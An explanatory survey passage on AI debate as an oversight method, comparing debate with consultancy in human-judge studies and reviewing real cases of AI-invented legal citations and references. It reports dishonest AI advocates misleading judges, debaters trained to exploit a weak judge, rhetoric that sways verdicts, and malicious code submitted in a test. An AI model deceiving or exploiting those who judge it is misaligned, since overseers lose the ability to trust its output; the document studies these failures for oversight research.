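Questions matter more in a consultancy, where they are the judge's only way to find out what the consultant has left out. Michael and colleagues read the consultancies in which judges had answered wrongly and found that in 52% of them the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. Khan and colleagues found that this was also the most common mistake with AI consultants. Omissions were hard to notice, as they were in the experiments with planted errors. In a debate, an opponent can supply the missing evidence. The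 judge then sees a contradiction, which is easier to notice than an omission.

A debater's claim also becomes more credible when the opponent does not dispute it. Judges learned less from human consultants than from debaters, even though consultants gave more quotes per round and their sessions lasted longer. A judge cannot check whether a consultant is lying when they say that the story never mentions something, but the same claim from a debater is probably true if the opponent does not object. Judges reported that consultancies felt considerably harder because they could not tell whether the consultant was lying or hiding something.

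In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence, and in 38% the judge had overlooked a clear argument from the honest side. In a quarter, the judge had stopped after a single round, before either side could answer the other. These percentages come from only about 25 mistakes in each format.

There is also a statistical reason why consultancy is harder. The judge sees one argument and has to decide whether it is good enough, while the judge of a debate can compare two. Human consultants who defended wrong answers were believed by judges in 40% of cases, so the detection rate was 60%. If half of the consultants were honest, the overall accuracy of 74% implies that judges rejected about 12% of the honest ones. This gives

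d′ = z(0.60) − z(0.12) ≈ 0.25 + 1.17 ≈ 1.4

A judge with a d′ of 1.4 who could compare an honest argument with a dishonest one would pick the honest one 84% of the time, the same accuracy that judges reached in debates.

The exact match is partly luck, because the figures come from small samples. The calculation also assumes that a judge forms a separate impression of each argument. Still, it suggests that hearing both sides could explain most of debate's advantage over consultancy, even if the debaters never answered each other. Rebuttals may still have helped by making up for the debaters' limited space, since each had only half as much as a consultant.

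Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, separated the two effects more directly, though with language models as judges. They compared debate with "double consultancy", in which the judge reads one advocate for each answer but the advocates do not respond to each other. When each side speaks only once, neither can rebut the other, so the two formats look the same to the judge, and accuracy was the same before training. After training, judges were more accurate with models trained to debate than with models trained for consultancy. Preparing for an opponent seems to make an advocate's arguments easier to judge, even when the opponent cannot reply.

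### Judges who already have an opinion

The judges of the hidden stories had no prior opinions about them, but people often have opinions about public controversies, and believable conclusions make people accept bad arguments. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate on factual claims about COVID-19, such as that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. The judges were 34 people who agreed with the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and 34 who were sceptical of it. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, with relevant scientific sources to cite. Judges gave an answer before and after each session, and could ask questions during it.

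| Judges | Before → after debate | Before → after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

According to the abstract, debate helped mainstream judges by 15.2 points and sceptical ones by 4.7, measured as final accuracy after debate minus final accuracy after consultancy. Debate itself raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups. The figures differ because consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptical ones somewhat more accurate.

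Mainstream judges lost accuracy mainly when they started with the right answer and the consultant argued against it. They gave up the right answer in 60% of these sessions, compared with 39% for sceptical judges. Perhaps people who trust scientific consensus are quicker to trust an AI that cites studies, but the experiment did not test this. In Rahman and colleagues' figures, judges who initially disagreed with the consultant switched to its answer in about 60% of sessions, although they write that consultants who disagreed with judges often met resistance.

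In the published table, judges finished with the right answer in 84% of sessions when the consultant was right and 37% when the consultant was wrong. These figures give a d′ of about 0.7, compared with about 0.6 for the same judges' first answers, so the consultant hardly changed the judges' ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, as in the quiz with Claude. In debate, d′ rose from 0.7 to 1.1 by the same calculation.

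Judges were too confident after both debates and consultancies, but more so after consultancies. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a person's stated confidence and the outcome, where lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debates. After consultancies they scored 0.335, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always saying "50%".

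At most 68 people judged the 448 debates and 448 consultancies, and several answers from one person provide less evidence than the same number from different people. The result is still encouraging, because groups with opposing opinions both moved towards the truth.

### Judges who start out wrong

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used newer debaters and less familiar topics. It reported five experiments with 507 participants on ten scientific and technical topics, including nuclear fusion, quantum computers and 3D-printed organs. Claude Opus 4.5 played both sides in the debates and the consultant in the consultations. Each participant chose between two statements, read a debate or questioned a consultant over three rounds, then chose again. Participants were told not to look anything up.

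In one debate, the true statement was that the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The other was that the government had only explored such flights and decided they were not viable. The honest debater pointed out that Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976. Its opponent replied that nobody can ban something that does not functionally exist. None of these assertions was marked as verified, so the judges had only the debaters' word to go by.

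Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debates (p = 0.028 after correction for multiple tests). It went from 51.3% to 48.8% after consultancies, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Confidence rose in both cases, but more after consultancies (from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale) than after debates (from 58 to 68).

Judges' accuracy before the debate was 41.3%, lower than guessing would give, because of the study's design. Carro and colleagues balanced the groups so that about half of the judges held a false general belief, such as that no reliable supersonic aircraft exist, and wrote each false statement to fit that belief. If judges had dropped their opinions and guessed at random after the debate, their accuracy would have risen to about 50% without their learning anything.

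The final accuracy of 57.6% (53 of 92 judges) is therefore less impressive than the rise. Guessing would produce 46 correct answers on average, with a standard error of 4.8, so 53 is about 1.5 standard errors above chance (p ≈ 0.18). The 95% confidence interval is roughly 47% to 67%. Judges with a false general belief improved most, from 20% to 44% correct, but most of them still chose the false statement after hearing both sides.

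The way people changed their minds is better evidence for debate:

| | Started wrong, ended right | Started right, ended wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
| Consultancy | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |

With debates, people who were right at the start switched much less often than those who were wrong, which suggests that the debates did more than make people doubt themselves. With a consultant, both groups switched at nearly the same rate, as one would expect if people followed the consultant whether or not it was right.

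The direct comparison of debate and consultancy is less certain. Final accuracy was nine points higher in the debate group, not much more than the standard error of the difference. The changes in accuracy differed by 19 points, a little over twice the standard error, but the debate group started ten points lower and so had more errors to correct.

The rules may also have helped the honest side. Each debater had to keep to its general position, so the dishonest one sometimes had to deny things that many people know, such as the existence of reliable supersonic aircraft. A dishonest debater that could choose its position might be harder to refute. The researchers also wrote the statements without having experts check them, so a few of the answers counted as right may be disputable.

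Carro and colleagues also asked some judges about a related statement that the debate had not covered. These judges' final accuracy was 58.4%, close to that of the other judges, but the 95% interval (49% to 67%) again included chance. The researchers interpret the similarity as a sign that what judges learn carries over to related questions. With samples this small, the similarity could also mean that neither group learned much.

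### Evidence and accuracy

The experiments that compared debate with consultancy produced very different levels of accuracy:

| Experiment | Evidence the judge saw | Before or without help | After consultancy | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | Quotes marked as genuine | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Michael and colleagues, human advocates | Quotes marked as genuine | about 50% | 74% | 84% |
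| Rahman and colleagues | Arguments with cited sources | 61–63% | 60% | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | Arguments only | 41–51% | 49% | 58% |

Judges were nine or ten points more accurate with debate than with consultancy every time, but their overall accuracy was much higher when they could rely on the quotes. In the last two experiments, judges who heard a single advocate were no more accurate than they had been without one.

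The experiments differed in their judges as well as their evidence. Michael and colleagues used many experienced debaters as judges, and Khan and colleagues trained and selected theirs. The judges in both experiments knew nothing about the stories, whereas many participants in the other two experiments started with a mistaken belief. Even so, the pattern fits the experiments with mazes and source links, in which people did better when the AI gave them something they could check.

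Research with model judges has had similar results. According to Carro and colleagues, debate does not consistently do better than asking the judge directly when debaters have no information that the judge lacks. They suggest that debate helps most when it supplies missing facts, and less when it has to change an existing belief. In their own experiments, debates often did not help the model judges, but many of those judges could already answer the questions correctly or had instructions to hold a false belief, so the results are a poor guide to how people would behave.

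### Several judges instead of one

If individual judges are unreliable, a panel might be better. When three people judge independently and each is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

This comes to 65% at p = 0.6 but only 35% at p = 0.4. Voting amplifies the judges' existing tendency, so it makes the verdict more accurate when most of them can see the truth and less accurate when most of them are fooled.

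Carro and colleagues tested voting with existing data by sorting 216 people who had judged debates into 72 groups of three. They then compared the groups' votes before and after the debates. With simple majority voting, the share of groups that were right rose from 43.1% to 62.5%. When votes were weighted by the judges' confidence, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3% (47 of 72 groups). Unlike the result for single judges, 65.3% is significantly better than chance (p ≈ 0.01), although this test does not account for the other ways the researchers could have formed the groups.

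The formula predicts most of this improvement. Groups of independent judges who are each right about 58.5% of the time should reach 62.5% accuracy by majority vote. Weighting votes by confidence changed the result in only two of the 72 groups, so it is unclear whether weighting helps.

The groups also behaved as the formula predicts when most of their members started with a false general belief. After the debates, the weighted vote was right in 86% of groups where most members had started with a true belief and in 44% of groups where most had started with a false one. Someone who puts together a panel on an unfamiliar subject does not know in advance whether most of its members hold a false belief. If they do, adding more people who share it would make the panel more likely to be wrong.

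In another experiment, 127 people read the debate and then discussed it in small groups for three to ten minutes before giving a final answer. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after they read the debate. After the discussion it was 62.2%, though they had become more confident. Discussion can spread a good argument, but it can also make judges' errors less independent, which removes the advantage of having several judges.

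Judges' confidence was a better guide to whether a judgement was right. Judges were right 61% of the time overall, and 74% of the time when their confidence was at least 75 out of 100. Khan and colleagues found the same with verified quotes, where judgements with at least 75% confidence were right 94% of the time and made up about two thirds of the total. A company that trains a model on judges' decisions could use only the confident ones, but it would then get little information about the questions that judges find hardest, which are the ones it needs debate for.

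### Rhetoric that works for either side

The claim that lies are harder to defend depends on judges responding mainly to the content of the arguments. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested whether presentation can change the verdict. They used four detective stories with known solutions. One AI accused the culprit, and the other accused an innocent suspect. Both had to keep to the facts of the story, which the judges had not read. The researchers then rewrote one side's arguments, for example by adding jargon, logical fallacies or extra length. Each of the 369 judges evaluated one debate, either original or altered.

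The changes moved verdicts towards the altered side by an average of 8.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 2.9 to 14.2. The researchers altered the honest side as often as the dishonest one, so this average measures how much the rhetoric helped whichever side used it. None of the four kinds of change had a significant effect by itself. Their estimated effects ranged from 7 to 11 points, but each estimate came from a fraction of the participants.

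The researchers first tried each altered debate on six language models, and kept it only if at least one model moved towards the altered side and none moved away. Ordinary jargon or padding, which has not been selected this way, might have a smaller effect. But arguments selected for their effect on people could have a larger one, because people and models may respond to different things. The longer arguments also contained an additional reason, so judges who found them more convincing may not have been responding to length alone.

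The honest side had little advantage in these debates. Judges were right 63% of the time when it spoke first and 41% of the time when it spoke second, or about half the time overall. The researchers had made the task hard by choosing the innocent suspect whom readers of the original story most often thought guilty. They attribute the 22-point gap to speaking order, but the honest side always spoke first in the same two stories and second in the other two, so differences between the stories could equally explain the gap.

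Noticing the rhetoric may offer some protection. The 30% of participants who correctly identified which side had used it chose that side less often than the others did (48% versus 63%). But they identified the side after giving their verdict, and people who have just rejected an argument may be more inclined to call it biased. Participants who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other reasons. Those who cited it may simply have been more careful readers, so it would be worth testing whether telling judges to look for such evidence improves their accuracy.

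In the experiment, only one side has the benefit of rhetoric. In the training that Irving and colleagues proposed, both debaters have the same incentive to learn whatever persuades judges, so the honest one could use the same tricks. If the tricks worked equally well for both, their effects would largely cancel out. Debate would become less accurate if the tricks helped the dishonest side more or distracted judges from the evidence.

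When Khan and colleagues selected arguments for persuasiveness, model judges became more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancies, because the selection helped honest debaters more than dishonest ones but helped dishonest consultants more than honest ones. The debate result is encouraging, but the debaters had verified quotes, and the researchers chose among finished arguments instead of training the models to win. Carro and colleagues cite a later experiment that trained debaters, with a weaker model as the judge. Answers to mathematical problems became more accurate, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

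## Misleading AI output outside the laboratory

Participants in experiments usually know that some of the AI output they see may be wrong. Lawyers, judges, civil servants and peer reviewers come across such output at work, often without knowing that an AI wrote it. Since 2023 they have built a public record of errors that somebody eventually noticed, most of them invented sources. In the best-documented cases, people usually found the error by looking something up rather than by spotting a fault in the argument.

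### Invented cases in court filings

Lawyers support their arguments with earlier court decisions, and language models sometimes invent decisions that look real. Cronkite News (2025) describes a brief in an Arizona benefits appeal whose citations included case numbers and the initials of real judges on the court. Three of the cited cases did not exist, and the judge found that 12 of the 19 were "fabricated, misleading, or unsupported".

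An order from the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California (2025) describes how one reader noticed errors in a legal brief prepared with AI. Michael Wilner, a retired judge appointed by the court to settle a dispute over documents, received the ten-page brief on 14 April 2025. He found its authorities persuasive, or at least intriguing, and looked them up in a legal database. He could not confirm two of them, so he emailed the lawyers, who sent a revised brief the same day. They had removed the two citations but left about half a dozen other errors. The full extent of the errors emerged four days later, after Wilner had ordered the lawyers to explain themselves and they admitted using AI. About nine of the 27 citations were wrong in some way.

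Wilner looked up the cases because the argument interested him, and he wrote that the invented material had almost ended up in a judicial order. He also observed that the false citations described the law almost correctly, so a reader who knew the law well would have found little to object to in the argument itself.

In *Noland v. Land* (2025), the California Court of Appeal found that 21 of the 23 quotations in a party's opening brief were fabricated. Most of the cases cited as their sources were real, so a search for a case name would usually have turned up a genuine decision. The judges discovered the fabrications by reading the decisions. The brief quoted one decision on the rules for deciding a case without a trial, but that decision never mentions the subject.

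These errors take different amounts of work to find. A search that takes seconds can expose an invented case, but checking a quotation requires opening the decision, and checking a description requires reading it. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports the company LawDistrict's analysis of 3,609 documented errors, in which 53% were invented cases, 26% were misrepresented cases and 20% were false quotations. If people check less when checking takes more work, invented cases would be overrepresented in such a list. The three categories also cover almost none of what Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, calls "arguments that quietly hurt the client", which are hard to expose with a search when they are built on real cases.

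Looking up a claim also fails if the same AI supplies the evidence. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* reports that in the 2023 case *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers whose citations had been challenged submitted copies of the supposed decisions, which ChatGPT had written too. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a Louisiana lawyer whose clerk had caught invented quotations in the first draft of a brief. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the brief without reviewing it. The judge checked its quotations against the original decisions and found seven false or misrepresented.

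### Errors that judges signed

Judges in the United States sometimes ask one side to draft an order for them to sign, so an invented case can end up in the court's own decision. *Shahid v. Esaam* (Watkins, 2025), a Georgia Court of Appeals opinion, describes an order that relied on two nonexistent cases in refusing to reopen a divorce. The husband's lawyer, who appears to have drafted the order, had cited both cases in an earlier filing, and the trial judge signed it. When the wife pointed out the invented cases on appeal, the husband's lawyer replied with a brief in which 11 of the 15 citations were invented or irrelevant.

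Another Georgia order stood for longer. According to FindLaw's *Hannah Renee Payne v. The State*, a trial judge's order of 12 September 2025, which a prosecutor had largely drafted with AI, refused a new trial to a woman convicted of murder. The state's Supreme Court asked the prosecutor about the order's citations at oral argument, and on 20 March 2026, about six months after the order, it demanded a written explanation. The justices listed nine citations that did not exist or did not support the point they were cited for. Their list missed at least two others in the same order, one that the prosecutor later admitted and one that the justices found when they kept looking.

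Noticing such an error may not be enough to undo it. *Trial Court’s Order Contained Hallucinated Mistake* (Berman, 2026) mentions a litigant who forfeited the claim that a court had wrongly relied on fictional cases.

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use* reports that two federal judges admitted their staff had used AI to draft faulty orders, which misquoted state law and referred to people who had nothing to do with the case. The parties knew who was involved, so they could have spotted the wrong names just by reading, but they would have needed to look up the state law to catch the misquotations.

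### Opponents who did not look

In a lawsuit, as in a debate before a judge, each side has an opponent with a reason to expose its errors. Opposing lawyers often point out invented cases, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*. NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage* describes a New York foreclosure appeal in which a lawyer on the bank's side found that six cases in the borrower's opening brief did not exist. The borrower defended the brief with more invented cases, and the appeal papers eventually contained 23 fake citations.

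Other opposing lawyers did not notice the errors. The defendants' lawyers in *Noland* answered the brief on its merits and seem to have learned of its fabrications only when the court raised them. UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* describes another New York appeal, in which judges preparing for the hearing found at least three apparently fictitious cases and ten misrepresentations of the law, and asked the opposing lawyer why he had not raised them. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a law blog, quotes a judge who faulted a lawyer for the same failure and objected to being "left as the last line of defense".

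Debate helps only if opponents look for errors, but a lawyer who expects to win anyway gains little by checking every citation, and someone has to pay for the hours. Judges have started to give lawyers more reason to check. ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on ‘non-offending counsel’ for AI missteps* reports a growing number of rebukes for lawyers who missed their opponents' fake citations, and at least two cases in which judges refused them fees or other relief.

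### Government reports and peer review

In July 2025 the Australian government published a report by the consultancy Deloitte on its welfare compliance system. Chris Rudge, a law researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that it credited a colleague with a book he had never heard of, on a subject that seemed outside her field. According to the Associated Press, he alerted the media to numerous fabricated references. A corrected version appeared in early October, and Deloitte agreed to repay part of its fee. Rudge became suspicious just by reading the report because he knew his colleague's work, but the footnote would have looked ordinary to a reader without that knowledge.

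In May 2025, the US government published a report on children's health. Within a week, reporters at NOTUS, a Washington news site, found that seven of the studies it cited apparently did not exist. They had searched for the studies and contacted the listed authors. The White House blamed formatting problems, so AI's role in the report is inferred from the kind of error.

Academic reviewers have missed invented references too. In January 2026 GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, reported that it had checked 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and confirmed about 100 invented references in 51 of them. The conference had accepted the papers about four months earlier. GPTZero's software searched for each reference, and people then checked the ones it could not find.

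The audit found invented references in 51 of 4,841 accepted papers, or about 1%. Nobody knows how many submissions with invented references the reviewers rejected, or whether they rejected any for that reason. Reviewers are also supposed to judge the research, which may be sound even if a reference is invented, and few of them look up every reference.

### Code and formal proofs

Some checkers can examine all of what they are judging. For example, the maintainer of an open-source project can inspect and run a contribution before accepting it. One such maintainer rejected malicious code during test runs by the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026.

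Mathematics allows an even stricter check. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by a model it had not released. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify that each step follows from earlier ones, so readers don't have to rely on how convincing the prose is. A mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim, because the computer would also accept a valid proof of a different theorem.

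People have not yet read the remaining manuscripts, and OpenAI warned that results without a formal proof could contain errors. Readers can look up the theorems that a manuscript relies on, but they have to follow a new argument to find a gap in it. If specialists worked through a random sample of the manuscripts and settled which proofs were flawed, researchers could count how many of those flaws earlier readers had noticed, which they can't do with the court cases.

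### What the counts leave out

Damien Charlotin, the legal researcher who wrote about *Mata*, maintains a public database of court decisions that deal with material invented by AI. It held 149 cases in June 2025 and 690 in mid-December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025), and 2,334 by 23 November 2026, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). A separate British tracker reached 100 cases in October, according to Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), but that number includes both suspected and confirmed cases.

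New cases seem to be getting rarer. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools, and doesn't think there are that many cases overall.

Some of the decline may be due to delayed reporting. The four quarterly figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from before 2026 if cases are counted by decision date. The database held 690 cases two weeks before the end of 2025. Most of the other 254 are probably older decisions that Charlotin found later, and the counts for the latest quarters may rise for the same reason. The decline could also mean that the remaining errors are harder to notice.

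These totals cannot be used to calculate a detection rate, because nobody knows how many errors the courts missed. The rate would be 50% if they missed as many faulty filings as the database contains, but 10% if they missed about 21,000. The database cannot be used to calculate a false alarm rate either, since a judge who looks up a suspicious citation and finds that it is real has no reason to write about it.

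Charlotin includes only decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material, apart from a few where AI use was alleged but not confirmed. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) points out that this leaves out many cases, because many fabrications go unnoticed and judges do not mention all the ones they notice. Most American decisions also come from state trial courts, whose rulings are mostly missing from the databases that researchers search. The two Georgia orders came from such courts and became widely known only because somebody appealed.

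Individual documents are a partial substitute. Wilner initially questioned two of about nine faulty citations, and the Georgia justices listed nine of at least eleven. These fractions probably overstate how well people detect errors in general, because a document enters the record only after someone has found at least one error in it. The known delays also overrepresent quick discoveries, because an error that takes two years to surface cannot yet appear among filings from 2026.

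Stanford researchers have estimated the share of court documents written with AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the complaints (the documents that open lawsuits) they examined from Santa Clara County in 2026, up from almost none in 2022. The estimate depends heavily on method, since one detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same complaints, depending on its settings. Even an exact figure would show only how many documents might contain AI errors, not how many do or how many of those errors a reader caught.

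The people involved also differ from paid participants in ways that could make them better or worse at detecting errors. A lawyer who signs a filing in an American federal court certifies that she has made a reasonable inquiry into the law, and a judge can fine her if she hasn't, which is a far stronger incentive than a bonus of a few cents. But she is usually short of time, wants the argument to succeed, and has not been told that someone may have planted an error in it. In LawDistrict's analysis, 60% of the American cases involved people representing themselves, who may not know that an AI can invent a court decision or where to check that a decision exists.
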